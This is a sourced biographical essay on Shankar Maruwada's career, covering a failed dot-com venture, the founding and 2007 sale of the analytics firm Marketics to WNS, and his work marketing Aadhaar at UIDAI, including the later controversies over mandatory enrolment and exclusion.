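# Shankar Maruwada's career: marketing analytics, Aadhaar and the EkStep Foundation

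## Education, Procter & Gamble and a failed internet company

Shankar Maruwada is an Indian marketer and entrepreneur who heads the EkStep Foundation, a Bengaluru non-profit he founded in 2015 with the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani and Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. He began his career in marketing at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, from 1996 to 2000, and then spent nearly three years on an internet venture that failed. In October 2002 he and two partners started Marketics, an analytics firm, which they sold in 2007. He then ran marketing for Aadhaar, the 12-digit identity number that a new government body set out in 2009 to issue to every resident of India.

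Early Childhood Matters' contributor profile *Shankar Maruwada* describes EkStep's field today as digital public infrastructure. The term means shared digital systems, such as identity or payments, on which governments, companies and charities build their own services. A bank, for instance, can check a new customer's identity against Aadhaar instead of devising its own scheme. In *From Seed to Forest*, a history produced with EkStep (Jha, 2023), Maruwada calls these systems "building blocks" from which other people make products. On a podcast he compared EkStep's learning software, Sunbird, to Linux, the free operating system that anyone may use and adapt, according to the summary in Do One Better Podcast's *Shankar Maruwada*. He began his career in a different field, at a company that sold soap.

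### Kharagpur, Ahmedabad and an offer from Infosys

Maruwada studied engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur and management at the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Ahmedabad. The IITs are public engineering universities and the IIMs are public business schools. Both admit a small minority of candidates through national examinations, and Indian employers prize their graduates. He names both institutions in Jha's history. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Shankar Maruwada* lists his qualifications as a B.Tech and an MBA. "MBA" is the usual shorthand, but his class of 1996 received a postgraduate diploma because the IIMs could not award degrees until 2018. Other biographies name the same two institutions, but several share whole sentences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

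Nearly everything else about Maruwada's life before 2002 comes from one interview. Rashmi Bansal (2008), in *Stay Hungry, Stay Foolish*, profiled 25 IIM Ahmedabad graduates who had started companies, and gave Maruwada a chapter titled "For Love, Not Money". Bansal graduated from the same school, whose centre for entrepreneurship published the book. She met him in Bangalore one December, evidently in 2007, some months after the sale of Marketics for an estimated $65 million, and she writes that his story struck her as a fairy tale. According to the blurb on Exotic India's *Stay Hungry Stay Foolish*, a bookseller's page, the book is meant to inspire business-school graduates "to look beyond placements and salaries".

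The interview is admiring and appears in a book about people who had succeeded by the time the author met them, so it naturally presents an early failure as training for what came later. The chapter also relies on Maruwada's account alone, without interviews with his first partners, customers or investors. Still, he gave Bansal unflattering figures, including a single buyer for one product, which makes the outline easier to trust. Few other accounts cover these years. Cypher's *Shankar Maruwada* (2025), a conference biography, goes straight from Procter & Gamble to Marketics without mentioning the venture in between.

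According to Bansal, Infosys offered Maruwada a job in 1993, as he was leaving engineering college. (He finished a two-year course in 1996, which he would have begun in 1994, so the offer may have come during his final year at Kharagpur, when companies recruit on campus.) He declined because he had decided on a career in management in class 11 and had gone to an IIT mainly for the name. "Later I used to curse myself," he told her. He thought he would have been one of the early employees. Infosys was already twelve years old, but it soon began giving shares to its staff, and many of them grew rich on the stock. He later worked with one of its founders, Nandan Nilekani, at Aadhaar.

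### Four years in marketing

At Ahmedabad, Maruwada found that finance did not suit him. He interned for a summer at Procter & Gamble (P&G) and joined its marketing side in 1996. Jha's history places his first working years in Mumbai. Cypher's biography says he learned brand marketing, consumer behaviour and strategy. Neither Bansal nor the biographers name a brand he managed or a result he achieved, so these four years have to be judged by what he says he learned from them.

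"Whatever I knew about analytics was from P&G," Maruwada told Bansal. Marketing analytics is statistical work on survey or sales data that helps a company decide how to price, advertise and sell. Consumer-goods companies rely largely on surveys. Researchers ask households what they buy and why, an analyst looks for patterns in the answers, and a brand manager uses those patterns to choose between, say, a lower price and a new advertisement. Maruwada learned analytics as a manager who used the results. He says Marketics later had an advantage because its people had also used analytics to make decisions, and could talk to clients about decisions without talking about models.

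P&G was a good place to learn this. The company dates its market research to 1924 and to a discussion of Ivory soap in the chief executive's office, so by the 1990s it had seventy years of practice. Outside reporting also gives some support for the value of the experience. Roy reported in *Data analytics skills plus domain knowledge*, a 2004 article in the Indian daily Business Standard, that Marketics needed specialists in statistical data mining and marketing professionals to work side by side, and listed P&G among the founders' former employers.

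Maruwada also credits P&G with the idea that a company should work on its culture deliberately, and he admired its attention to values and ethics. In the chapter, culture means a set of daily behaviours that senior people have to show first if they want others to follow. Founders often say such things after a success, and Marketics already had more than 200 employees and a buyer when he said this. P&G certainly gave him a circle of former colleagues, including S. Ramakrishnan, who became his partner in two companies.

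He left because he could see that promotion would bring much the same work. He told Bansal about a recurring dream in which he was promoted again and again until, at fifty, he had to tell his descendants what he had done with his life: "Sold soap, sold more soaps, sold yet more soaps". Around that time, a former classmate who worked in venture capital came to him with a business plan and an opening for a marketer. Maruwada resigned, by his own account without much thought.

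Money played a larger part than the dream suggests. Friends had warned Maruwada not to go into an internet company for the money, and to expect many ups and downs if he went in for other reasons. In Jha's history, he recalls being reminded years later that he had described the plan at home as a "cool game" that would earn an obscene sum within two or three years and let him retire. Both memories may well be accurate, since many people who joined internet companies that winter were both bored and hopeful.

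### apnaguide.com

The company was apnaguide.com, a website of consumer reviews (*apna* is Hindi for "one's own"). Bansal dates it to January 2000. Its three partners were Maruwada; a colleague whom Bansal calls only Malini; and Shailendra Malani, a computer-science graduate and the main force behind the venture. They modelled the site on Epinions, an American website where shoppers reviewed things they had bought.

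The site would be free to readers and earn its revenue from manufacturers and other companies, which would use it to establish relationships with consumers. Maruwada mentions two forms of this. In customer relationship management (CRM), a company records each customer's dealings with it and uses that record to treat the customer individually. In database marketing, a company sells to known people on a list, chosen for what the list reveals about them. A person who reads six reviews of washing machines is probably about to buy one, and a manufacturer would presumably pay to know that. The plan therefore depended on first attracting enough visitors to be worth reaching, then finding companies willing to pay to reach them.

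The apnaguide partners raised money easily. They put in some of their own and then raised Rs 1 crore (10 million rupees, roughly $230,000 at the time) from angel investors, private individuals who back a company in its first months. They planned to spend the crore on the website and on marketing to bring in traffic. Investors in India were willing to spend generously at the time. The software group Satyam had just bought the web company IndiaWorld for Rs 500 crore. Cambridge Associates' *Indian Venture Capital Investing* (2000) estimated that the country had a pool of about $1 billion in venture capital, which would probably double within twelve months.

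Then technology shares collapsed. By April 2000, three months after the start, the team had concluded that the dot-com boom was over and that it had to preserve its remaining cash. The website now had little chance of succeeding, because a review site needs many people to write reviews and the team could no longer afford the marketing it had planned to attract them. The partners kept the site running with minimal upkeep and looked for something else to sell.

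MouthShut, another Indian consumer review site, was incorporated in 2000 and was still operating in 2005, when Business Standard described it as carrying information on 67,000 products in more than 117 categories. Its survival does not show that it was profitable, and it may have had more money or more patience than apnaguide. But it is evidence against the simplest explanation of apnaguide's failure, that Indians in 2000 would not write or read reviews online.

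### From website to software

Malani had technical training, so the partners next rebuilt parts of apnaguide's code as a CRM module that a company could install or use to run small websites for its customers. The work took six months and cost much less because they reused existing components. Maruwada thought it was a good product, but only one company bought it, a leading Indian bank that Bansal does not name.

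Many others had shown interest. "It's another thing to actually spend money on it," Maruwada said of the companies that professed to care about consumer relationships, and he concluded that the product had been too futuristic for India. Market figures from the time only partly support this. In July 2001 Rediff, an Indian news site, reported industry surveys that put the Indian CRM market at around $113 million. The number comes from an article in which a CRM company was forecasting its own rapid growth, so it may well be inflated. Even a fraction of it would mean that some Indian firms were buying such systems from other suppliers. A bank has good reason to prefer an established supplier for its customer records over a handful of people with software adapted from a review site. Neither Bansal nor Maruwada mentions competitors.

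The software also shared a weakness with the website. Both needed companies to pay for much the same thing, closer relations with consumers. Rewriting the code saved programming work but did not establish whether such customers existed. The partners had not tested this before they raised money to attract traffic, and afterwards they could test it only by trying to sell.

### Intercept

At this point apnaguide came into contact with Intercept, a company in the same business led by P&G people. Intercept had started as an internet advertising agency. Sharan (1999) interviewed its founders, S. Ramakrishnan and V. Krishnaraj, both formerly of P&G, for *To ad or not to ad is the answer* in December 1999, when the agency was new. WestBridge Capital's portfolio page, *Intercept*, describes the company as a provider of CRM technology and marketing services and dates the first investment to 2000. Intercept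 wanted apnaguide's technology, and the two companies merged under Intercept's name in October 2001.

Pande, in *Never say die*, a Business Standard article of March 2007, instead says that Ramakrishnan, Vinay Misra and "Shankar Marwada" launched Intercept together in 1999. Bansal's account is more plausible, because Sharan, writing at the time, mentions only Ramakrishnan and Krishnaraj, WestBridge Capital lists Ramakrishnan as the sole founder, and by Bansal's dates Maruwada was still at P&G in 1999. Pande was writing about Marketics, whose three founders had all worked at Intercept, and probably confused the beginnings of the two companies.

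The merged company sold two more installations of the CRM software, billing Rs 12 lakh (1.2 million rupees, about $25,000). That gave the product three customers, and the two later sales together brought in about an eighth of what apnaguide had raised from its angels. Ramakrishnan told Pande that Intercept's clients had been dot-coms and that they had gone bust, not the concept. He was a founder defending his idea, but his account does explain why merging two struggling companies could not rescue either. Established Indian companies would not buy apnaguide's product, and Intercept's clients were disappearing.

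Intercept was running out of cash when a venture capital firm, which Bansal does not name, withdrew promised funding at the last minute. Deshpande (2002) wrote that March in *A Fresh Look at IT Entrepreneurship in India* that most investors had become "understandably, overcautious" about new investments. Two years earlier, a business plan had been enough to raise a crore. Intercept had a working product and a few paying customers, but its sales were too small to keep it going without the investment.

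Maruwada was the only one of apnaguide's three founders left, since Malini and Malani had both moved to the United States. He calls Malani the real entrepreneur of the group and says Malani taught him how an entrepreneur differs from a manager. He told Bansal that his own contribution was to be in the right place and to persevere.

"So one fine day, we walked out of Intercept," he said. Bansal writes that the parting was clearly not friendly. The quarrel is hard to reconstruct because Ramakrishnan, who had founded Intercept, also left, and Bansal doesn't say who stayed or what they thought of the departure. In its last months, Intercept had tried and failed to sell analytics to companies in the United States. Maruwada, Ramakrishnan and their colleague Vinay Mishra thought the opportunity was great but Intercept's approach was wrong. In October 2002 they started Marketics to try it themselves,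 this time without venture capital.

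## Marketics: building and selling an analytics firm

The three partners provided Marketics' initial funding themselves and held equal shares. Ramakrishnan became chief executive and found the clients. Mishra managed client relations, and by 2007 he was doing so from the United States. Maruwada told Bansal that he did some selling but mainly led delivery from Bangalore, which meant running the analysts' work and building the organisation. His title in 2004 was chief marketing officer, but Roy explained that year that he helped clients with their marketing and did none for Marketics itself. Ramakrishnan usually spoke to reporters, so press coverage of the company mostly gives his view.

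Maruwada says the company started in October 2002. In August 2004, Roy wrote that it had started a little over a year and a half earlier, around the beginning of 2003. Daily Research News Online's *Four-Year-Old MR Offshoring Firm Goes for $65m* (2007) also gave 2003. The partners may have begun work in the autumn of 2002 and registered the company, or signed a client, some months later.

### What clients bought

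A project usually began when a manager at a large consumer company had a decision to make. Sometimes a client had no particular question and asked Marketics to look through its data for anything useful. The data might be survey answers, purchase and credit records, or notes of customers' calls and complaints. According to Roy, the analysts cleaned it, fitted statistical models to find patterns, and worked out a set of actions for the manager, who did not have to look at the statistics.

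In a hypothetical example, a detergent maker has to decide which households should get a discount coupon. The manager is inclined to send more to loyal customers because they redeem the most. The analysts compare households that received coupons with similar households that did not, and find that loyal customers buy ten packets a year either way, while occasional customers buy four with a coupon and two without. They recommend sending the coupons to occasional customers, since coupons for loyal customers give money away without increasing sales.

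*Exhibit 4.1*, the contract under which the outsourcing company WNS bought Marketics in 2007, defines the business. The definition includes segmentation (dividing customers into groups that behave alike) and predictive modelling (using past records to estimate what a customer will do next), but excludes market research. When sceptics asked the founders early on why market-research companies could not provide analytics themselves, Maruwada answered that they weren't doing it.

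### Building without venture capital

After Intercept, the partners decided to earn more than they spent and to take no venture capital, because they wanted full control of how the company grew. Roy reported that Marketics had been profitable from day one, but Maruwada told Bansal that it took about six months to break even, during which the founders drew no salaries. Maruwada's version is less flattering and probably more accurate. Once the company broke even, profits paid for its expansion.

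Several advisers became investors in Marketics, though Maruwada says the company needed their advice more than their cash. One investor was K. Ganesh, founder of the call-centre company CustomerAsset, who was on Marketics' board by 2004.

Marketics also decided early not to sell in India. After apnaguide, Maruwada found it refreshing that American clients would pay well for good work. Natarajan's *Why did Marketics sell out?* summarises an analysis in the Economic Times, an Indian business daily, that put analytics at $20 to $120 an hour, compared with $8 to $13 for ordinary outsourced office work. Ramakrishnan also told Pande (2007), in *'Ramki' dreamt big and won*, that a small company could easily waste its people on every expression of interest, so Marketics concentrated on one country. By then it had begun selling in Britain and was considering India.

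Procter & Gamble's American parent was the first client. Its name made other companies willing to listen to Marketics, and its many managers could recommend the firm to one another. Marketics offered each new client a small pilot project, so that managers could judge the work before risking much money. Satisfied managers then told colleagues, and some hired Marketics again when they changed employers. Maruwada credited referrals with 80 per cent of the company's growth.

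In 2004 Marketics' clients also included Coca-Cola, the sports broadcaster ESPN and the holiday-exchange company RCI. WNS counted only nine client companies when it took over Marketics, whereas Maruwada spoke of individual managers in 30 to 40 countries. Both can be true, since Marketics sold to one manager at a time inside a few multinationals. That made growth cheap but left the company dependent on very few customers.

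For its first two years Marketics hired people only a year or two out of college and trained them itself. The founders had previously employed senior people who insisted on doing things the way they had learned elsewhere, and Maruwada found it hard to argue with them about judgement. The young staff worked through the night for a client when necessary and stayed at home the next day. The company offered share options to 80 of its roughly 200 employees, many of whom received them when the founders already knew a sale was close. Of some 50 staff with MBAs, only three had left by the end of 2007. That was remarkably low turnover for Indian outsourcing at the time, although it covers less than a quarter of the workforce.

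### Growth and revenue

Maruwada would not tell Bansal what Marketics earned, but he described its relative growth. If first-year revenue was 400, it was 1,600 in the second year, 3,500 in the third and 7,000 in the fourth, and profits grew at roughly the same rate.

Published revenue figures for Marketics differ, but they may cover different years. Business Standard's *WNS buys B'lore-based Marketics for $65 million* (2007) gave close to $4 million without naming a year. FinanceAsia's *India's first listed BPO announces acquisition* cited market sources for a figure of $4 million in the financial year 2005–06. On its May 2007 results call, WNS (2007) gave management estimates of about $6.7 million in revenue and about $1.7 million in net income for the year that had just ended.

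| Year to March | Marketics' revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $3 million (forecast) | Roy |
| 2006 | $4 million | FinanceAsia |
| Not stated | Close to $4 million | Business Standard |
| Not stated | $5–6 million | Natarajan |
| 2007 | $6.7 million | WNS |
| 2008 | About $12 million (forecast) | WNS |

The figures differ mostly because they cover different years. The $4 million figure is for the year before the $6.7 million one, and the $5–6 million figure was probably an outsider's guess for the year then ending. WNS had the best access to the accounts, though nobody had yet audited its figures to American standards.

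The forecast for 2005 is harder to reconcile with these figures. If 7,000 on Maruwada's index stands for $6.7 million, then 1,600 stands for about $1.5 million, half of what Roy reported Marketics was likely to make that year. The comparison is rough because Maruwada did not say when his four years began. But WNS also reported that revenue had grown by about 100 per cent a year for three years, which implies about $1.7 million for the year to March 2005. Marketics was growing very fast, but from a smaller base than the newspaper's forecast suggested.

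### The "pioneer" claim

A later speaker biography on a University of California San Diego website says Maruwada "pioneered data analytics in India" through Marketics. Cypher's later biography calls the company "India's earliest successful data analytics startup".

Several others had entered the analytics business before Maruwada. Fractal, which Natarajan lists alongside Marketics, started in Mumbai in 2000. Ganesh had launched an analytics business inside CustomerAsset before he invested in Marketics. Intercept, where the founders of Marketics got the idea, had also tried analytics. Marketics had no Indian clients, so its founders can hardly have introduced Indian companies to analytics either.

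But they were among the first to build a profitable business selling marketing analytics from India to large American companies. Natarajan's summary called Marketics "pioneering" in March 2007, before Maruwada had any public role that might have led people to exaggerate. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's phrase, "one of India's pioneering data analytics firms", is therefore fair. Cypher's stronger claim depends on what counts as success. Marketics sold for a high price because of its prospects, but by then two competitors, Evalueserve and the New Jersey company marketRx, already had revenues of $30 million to $40 million.

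### Why the founders sold

In January 2007 Marketics had about 220 employees and plenty of cash. Maruwada told Bansal that the founders thought about raising money then because they did not urgently need it. They had learned at apnaguide and Intercept that good periods end, and they doubted that the three of them could run a much larger company. Clients were also beginning to want analytics as part of a bundle of services, and a company that sold only analytics had to wait until a client needed exactly that.

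The founders could have raised capital, hired experienced managers and bought other firms. Marketics had considered US acquisitions as early as 2004. But Maruwada thought expanding this way would take too long and distract them from the business. The alternative was to join a company that already had the customers. According to FinanceAsia, Marketics was aiming for revenue of $100 million within four years, which would have required it to keep doubling every year. In Daily Research News Online's report, Ramakrishnan said that WNS would bring financial strength, access to customers, infrastructure and help with recruitment.

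People in the industry argued at the time that no analytics firm could grow very large by itself. Jaswinder Chadha, who ran marketRx, said an Indian analytics company could easily reach $4–6 million in revenue but would find it extremely difficult to reach $40 million. Ganesh had started an analytics business and a call centre together at CustomerAsset, and he said that in their second year analytics brought in $10,000 a month and the call centre $700,000. He thought an analytics firm might reach $100 million but never a billion.

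The comparison is partly persuasive. A call centre can add hundreds of people to one long contract, while an analytics firm has to find skilled staff for each new problem and then find the next problem. But Ganesh stood to gain from the sale he was explaining, and Chadha's own company had reached the $40 million he called so difficult. Fractal later passed $100 million a year as an independent company, but it took much longer than the four years Marketics' founders had in mind and used large outside investments, which they had refused from the start. Their choice to sell makes sense given how quickly they wanted to grow.

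Maruwada told Bansal, "We became rich," and admitted that this had been part of the motivation.

### What WNS paid

WNS, a Mumbai company that handled work such as insurance claims and accounting for other businesses, had listed its shares in New York in July 2006. In March 2007 it announced a non-binding agreement to buy Marketics for up to $65 million in cash. The parties signed the contract on 20 April, according to WNS's annual report for that year, and completed the sale in early May.

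The reported sale price of $65 million was the maximum WNS could pay. WNS's *Form 6-K*, a quarterly report to American regulators, sets out the terms. WNS paid $30 million at the outset, and a third party held $2.5 million of this in escrow. The sellers could earn up to $35 million more, payable in July 2008, depending on Marketics' results for the year to March 2008. WNS received 75.1 per cent of the shares immediately, and the rest stayed in escrow until it made the second payment.

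The sellers earned nearly all of it. WNS's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for fiscal 2008, records a debt of $33.7 million for the second payment, which brings the total to about $63.7 million. The debt was gone from WNS's balance sheet by March 2009, so the company had presumably paid the sellers by then. Maruwada's share was less than a third, because the advisers who had invested and the employees with options also had claims on the money.

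Bansal wrote that the price was 15 times Marketics' current profits. That implies profits of about $4.3 million, more than the company's entire revenue by the lowest press estimate. WNS's finance chief, Zubin Dubash, confirmed to an analyst on the company's results call that the multiple referred to expected earnings for the year to March 2008. Bansal met Maruwada during that year, so "current" may have been right when she wrote it down. The $65 million price was about 38 times the $1.7 million profit that Marketics had made in the year before the sale. Investors had paid a similar multiple, 36, for WNS when it went public.

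Very little of what WNS bought was tangible. Of the initial cost of $31.4 million, including fees, its accountants assigned $190,000 to property and equipment, nearly $9 million to customer relationships and $20.8 million to goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot match to any particular asset. WNS was mostly paying for growth that had not happened yet, so it made more than half the price depend on the following year's results.

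### At WNS

WNS placed Marketics in its research and analytics unit under one of its executives, Anish Nanavaty. WNS's chief executive, Neeraj Bhargava, told investors that the Marketics team's immediate priority was to meet its targets for the year. Maruwada told Bansal that by December 2007 the two companies had combined their sales work and WNS had introduced Marketics to more than 100 of its clients. Day-to-day operations remained separate. He considered the cultures vastly different, with 17,000 people at WNS and 250 at Marketics. Staff turnover at WNS had been about 40 per cent in the year before the purchase.

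He described himself then as free of financial motives and absorbed in the work. But the second payment was seven months away and depended on results up to March, so the founders also had a very strong financial reason to stay. The results were evidently good enough. WNS attributed $9.0 million of its fiscal 2008 revenue from new clients to the acquisition. This is below the forecast of about $12 million, but it covers only eleven months and probably excludes analytics sold to existing WNS clients.

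All three founders were still there when Bansal visited. "Till the point we believe we can add value, we will be around," Maruwada said, and he did not rule out leaving. Biographies such as Cypher's go from the sale to Aadhaar without giving a date for his departure. He must have left after December 2007, most likely after the second payment fell due in July 2008. He no longer needed a salary by the time he joined the Aadhaar project.

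## Marketing Aadhaar at UIDAI

Maruwada left Marketics in 2008 and joined the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in July 2009, according to afaqs, an advertising trade publication that interviewed him about a year later. The government had created UIDAI by executive order in January 2009 and made Nandan Nilekani its chairman in July, so Maruwada was among the first to join. He stayed until February 2012. The trade press gave his title as head of demand generation, communication and awareness. ISB's *Decoding Growth Digital Transformation*, a business school's podcast page about the campaign, shortens this to demand generation and marketing. Demand generation is marketing meant to make people want something, in this case an identity number that the government described as voluntary.

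### How Aadhaar works

Ram Sewak Sharma, the civil servant who was UIDAI's first chief executive, gives two reasons for the project in his later doctoral thesis, *Identity Schemes for Citizens* (Sharma, 2018). Many people could not claim government services because they had no identity document. Government lists also contained duplicates and "ghosts", invented people whose benefits somebody else collected. UIDAI therefore had to enrol everyone and give each person only one number.

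At an enrolment station, an operator typed in a resident's name, address, sex and date of birth, took a photograph, and scanned the fingerprints and irises. UIDAI's computers compared the scans with every existing record, and if they found no match, UIDAI issued a number. The number had 12 digits, though early press reports said 16. As Maruwada has pointed out, stations could enrol people offline, which mattered in villages without a reliable connection. The operator saved the files and sent them later.

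Once enrolled, a resident could give their Aadhaar number and a fingerprint at a bank, and UIDAI would confirm whether the two matched. Maruwada says the system only proves identity and does not make anyone a citizen or entitle them to benefits.

Aadhaar was hard to market. People with a passport and a driving licence gained little from another form of identity, while people with no papers often lived where advertising did not reach. The number was also of little use until banks, schools and government offices accepted it, and they had little reason to do so while few people had one. Maruwada had faced a similar problem at apnaguide, but UIDAI had public money, and the government could tell its own departments to ask for the number.

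### Officials and recruits

Nilekani asked the software industry's association to lend UIDAI people at its members' expense. *How Aadhaar got its identity* (Aiyar, 2017), an extract from a history of the project, describes many recruits as coming on sabbatical from their companies, others as volunteers, and some as consultants working through a separate institute. Aiyar does not place Maruwada in any of these groups or explain how Nilekani recruited him. UIDAI's *Guidelines for recruitment of personnel on Sabbatical/Secondment* (2011) appeared two years after he started, so they don't establish the terms on which he joined either.

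Career officials and private-sector recruits did not get on at first. Maruwada told Aiyar that there was a lot of tension and "a lot of judging of actions and words". He said city people like himself distrusted government and thought companies were transparent, but he came to think that government was far more transparent because of its checks and balances. Sharma remembered that people saw him as the leader of the officials and Nilekani as the leader of the private-sector group. The recruits would email a half-formed idea to everyone, while officials sent theirs through the proper channels. The two groups also argued about open recruitment, which Sharma wanted and got, and about how quickly UIDAI could buy things without breaking procurement rules.

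In January 2011 Nilekani told Naqvi and Bisht (2011) that he had "terrific cooperation from everybody". But *Selling the dream* (2020), The Week's review of Sharma's memoir, quotes Sharma as disturbed by the "fissures" and reports that Nilekani had also expressed disappointment. The later recollections are probably closer to what happened, because Nilekani was speaking to reporters mid-project and had good reason to present a united team.

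By late November 2011 most of the volunteers and sabbatical staff had left, many because their terms had ended, so Maruwada's departure three months later was not unusual.

### The advisory council

In February 2010 UIDAI appointed an Awareness and Communications Strategy Advisory Council and gave it 90 days to propose a strategy. Sachdeva (2010), in *UID Authority forms awareness and communications strategy advisory council*, lists five members:

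- Kiran Khalap, of the brand consultancy Chlorophyll;
- Santosh Desai, chief executive of Future Brands;
- Praveen Tripathi, of the adhesives company Pidilite;
- Sumeet Vohra, of Procter & Gamble India;
- D. K. Bose, a trustee of the Centre for Advocacy and Research, who specialised in social and rural marketing.

Khalap chaired the council, according to a MediaNews4U profile of him. Maruwada was not listed as a member. He ran the UIDAI department that would have to use the council's advice, and presumably worked closely with its members, but the June 2010 strategy was formally the council's.

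### Who named Aadhaar

UIDAI announced the name Aadhaar at a meeting in Delhi on 26 April 2010. Until then everyone had called the number the UID, which Nilekani thought confusing because people rearranged the letters into DUI and IUD, according to Governance Now's *UID project to be called 'Aadhaar'* (2010). *Aadhaar* means "foundation" or "support" and exists in most Indian languages. Dhaneshwar Ram, a villager from Azamgarh in Uttar Pradesh, unveiled the name and logo. The Hindu reported that he told the audience how hard it had been to get even a certificate of residence without papers.

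Cypher says Maruwada "coined the now-iconic name" Aadhaar, and Early Childhood Matters also says that he named the initiative. The word is far older than the project, so he cannot have invented it, but he could have suggested it as the name.

In 2010, people involved described the choice of the name Aadhaar as a joint decision. Nilekani said at the launch that "we wanted a name" that could communicate the project's promise to residents. Khalap also said "we wanted" when he explained the choice to Sindhu in *How to sell Aadhar*, a newspaper article published that May. A trade press article reported that the name was chosen over many other options, and quoted Maruwada on other matters without crediting him with the name. That July, a member of parliament asked about the name, and the minister's reply, *Changing Name of UID* (2010), explained its meaning without saying who thought of it.

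Maruwada may still have suggested the name. He led marketing at UIDAI when it chose the name, and finding one was part of his department's job. A committee can choose a word that one person proposed, and governments rarely credit individual staff. But the two profiles are weak evidence that he alone came up with it, because they appeared long afterwards and served to introduce him as a speaker or contributor.

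Atul Pande, a graphic artist from Pune, designed the Aadhaar logo, a red and yellow sun with a fingerprint across its centre. He won a national competition that UIDAI opened in February 2010 and the council judged. UIDAI counted more than 2,000 entries, though Governance Now put the number above 3,000. According to UIDAI's announcement, *Aadhaar: The UID brand name and logo*, the winning design had to be easy to understand across the country and convey equal access to services for the poor. Pande beat four other finalists and received Rs 1 lakh (then about $2,200).

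### Communicating to a billion

The council delivered its report, *Aadhaar: Communicating to a Billion*, in June 2010. According to Indian Television's *AADHAAR* (2010), Khalap warned at the handover against relying too heavily on conventional media in a country with a rich oral tradition, and Sharma wanted to prevent misleading promises and rumours locally.

*UIDAI*, an article Pillai wrote a week after the handover, gives the fullest description of the council's advice. The council proposed broadcasting, outdoor advertising and entertainment, but put particular effort into places that television and newspapers did not reach. There UIDAI was to work through people villagers already knew, such as schoolteachers, health workers, village heads and members of co-operatives. National staff would brief state staff, who would brief districts, and districts would brief villages. India's polio campaign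 was one model. Like the campaign, UIDAI would paint the logo on village council buildings, post offices and railway stations. It would also put on street plays.

Council members also discussed what to tell people. Khalap asked whether an advertisement for a migrant family should address the mother or the head of the household, and whether it should promise a better future for a child or security for everyone. Desai described the typical customer as someone who pays more than others for the same thing because they are poor. He thought people would enrol more readily in groups, so UIDAI should first find those who saw the point of the number and let them persuade others.

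Maruwada's recorded contribution to the plan is small. He told afaqs that Hindustan Unilever, a consumer-goods company whose products reached about eight million shops, could help spread the message, and that doing so would be in its interest too. Hindustan Unilever was a rival of Procter & Gamble, where Maruwada had trained. He also said that the largest existing biometric database, which the United States used for visitors, was a tenth of the size UIDAI proposed.

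UIDAI planned to spend Rs 50 crore (about $11 million) on advertising for the pilot alone, or about Rs 100 crore including people and infrastructure. It invited agencies to compete for the creative and media work. Most of the contact with residents was handled by "registrars", the state governments, banks and other bodies that had agreed to enrol people. By mid-2010 Karnataka, Bihar, Andhra Pradesh and the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation had signed up. UIDAI's *Brand Guideline* describes a small UIDAI team that worked with advertising and public-relations agencies to help each registrar run its campaign. Registrars also had to devise their own campaigns for homeless people, migrants and nomads. A volunteer, Raju Rajagopal, built UIDAI's links with charities.

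Maruwada therefore directed the central part of an effort that many other organisations carried out. Neither the 2010 press reports nor his later profiles credit him with a particular advertisement or a measured rise in enrolment.

### Two hundred million people

Noy's *State and society reimagined* records that UIDAI issued its first numbers in September 2010 in Tembhli, a village in Maharashtra. When Maruwada left about 17 months later, it had enrolled roughly 200 million people; Nilekani put the figure at more than 200 million in an interview from around that time, McKinsey's *For every citizen, an identity*. Most of the growth came after Maruwada left. The total reached about 600 million by March 2014, slightly ahead of the four-year target Nilekani had announced at the launch of the Aadhaar name, and passed a billion by mid-2016.

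It is hard to judge how much of the early growth came from marketing. Nilekani attributed the growth to people's need for identity papers to open a bank account, buy a mobile connection or get a job, particularly after moving to another part of the country. If he is right, a great deal of demand existed before anyone advertised. UIDAI also paid agencies about $1 for each person they enrolled, which gave them a reason to find people and bring them in. MIT Tata Center's *Nandan Nilekani talks Aadhaar, entrepreneurship and mousetraps* (2014) reports that getting people to come was relatively easy.

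*Lessons from Aadhaar* (2019), a background paper for an Oxford University commission, counts the branding among the project's achievements. UIDAI itself was less satisfied. After the first phase of enrolment, it sought a contractor to study the "communication gaps" among residents and suggest improvements to the national campaign. The name and logo were probably a success, since a single word and picture worked across many languages, but there is much less evidence that the campaign as a whole persuaded people.

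### When the number became a requirement

Maruwada has said that he wanted to create demand for Aadhaar rather than force people to apply. Tripathi, a council member, made a similar point in 2010: "People should be asking for Aadhaar." Over the following years, government departments increasingly required the number for benefits that people already received.

Compulsory enrolment was a possibility from the start. At the launch of the name, Nilekani said that the first uses would be wages under the rural job-guarantee scheme and subsidised food. UIDAI's 2010 strategy document promised that UIDAI itself would not make enrolment compulsory, but left governments and registrars free to do so. The legal researcher Usha Ramanathan, writing in 2015, took this as proof that UIDAI had never meant enrolment to be a free choice. Sharma's second reason for the project also suggests that enrolment would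 have to be compulsory. If enrolment is voluntary, a department cannot tell the ghosts on its list from real people who have not enrolled. To remove the ghosts, it has to stop paying everyone who does not produce a number.

Maruwada's department could make the number attractive, but ministries and state governments decided whether people needed it. They made most of those decisions after he left. According to Mukherjee's *India's Aadhaar ID system delivers benefits but at risk of widespread fraud*, the government piloted direct cash transfers about a year before the 2014 election, and Narendra Modi's government then greatly expanded them. Officials also tied cooking-gas subsidies and scholarships to the number. The mobile operators' association GSMA (2017) noted growing pressure on people to enrol to secure payments, even though the government still called Aadhaar voluntary.

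UIDAI suffered a serious setback during Maruwada's time there, when a parliamentary committee in December 2011 rejected the bill that would have given it a basis in law. Firstpost's *Dissent on Aadhaar*, a review of a book of critical essays edited by the economist Reetika Khera, complains that the government mostly ignored the committee. The book quotes Nilekani as saying that his strategy against opposition was to act quickly and quietly and to build a coalition of powerful interests. The project's national advertising campaign was not quiet, but it promoted the number's benefits and did not invite a debate about whether to have it. UIDAI worked without its own law until 2016, and Sharma admits in his memoir that this became a debilitating problem.

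### Exclusion and privacy

Khera (2019) describes how the requirement affected Kapil Paikra, a man in Chhattisgarh who had been bedridden since a road accident in 2009. He lost his food rations because he could not get to an enrolment centre to obtain an Aadhaar number. "Can I carry his bed to the Aadhaar enrolment centre?" Savitri Paikra asked. Khera accepts that only a tiny fraction of people lacked a number by then, but in India that is still a great many people, often those who most need help. People with a number still had to link it to each scheme separately, which can mean a hard journey for an old person.

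Other people lost benefits because of faulty records. In Rajasthan, campaigners went door to door and found 1,308 living pensioners whom the state had struck off as dead. More advertising would not have helped them or the Paikras, who wanted to enrol, because the harm came from cutting people off when the process failed.

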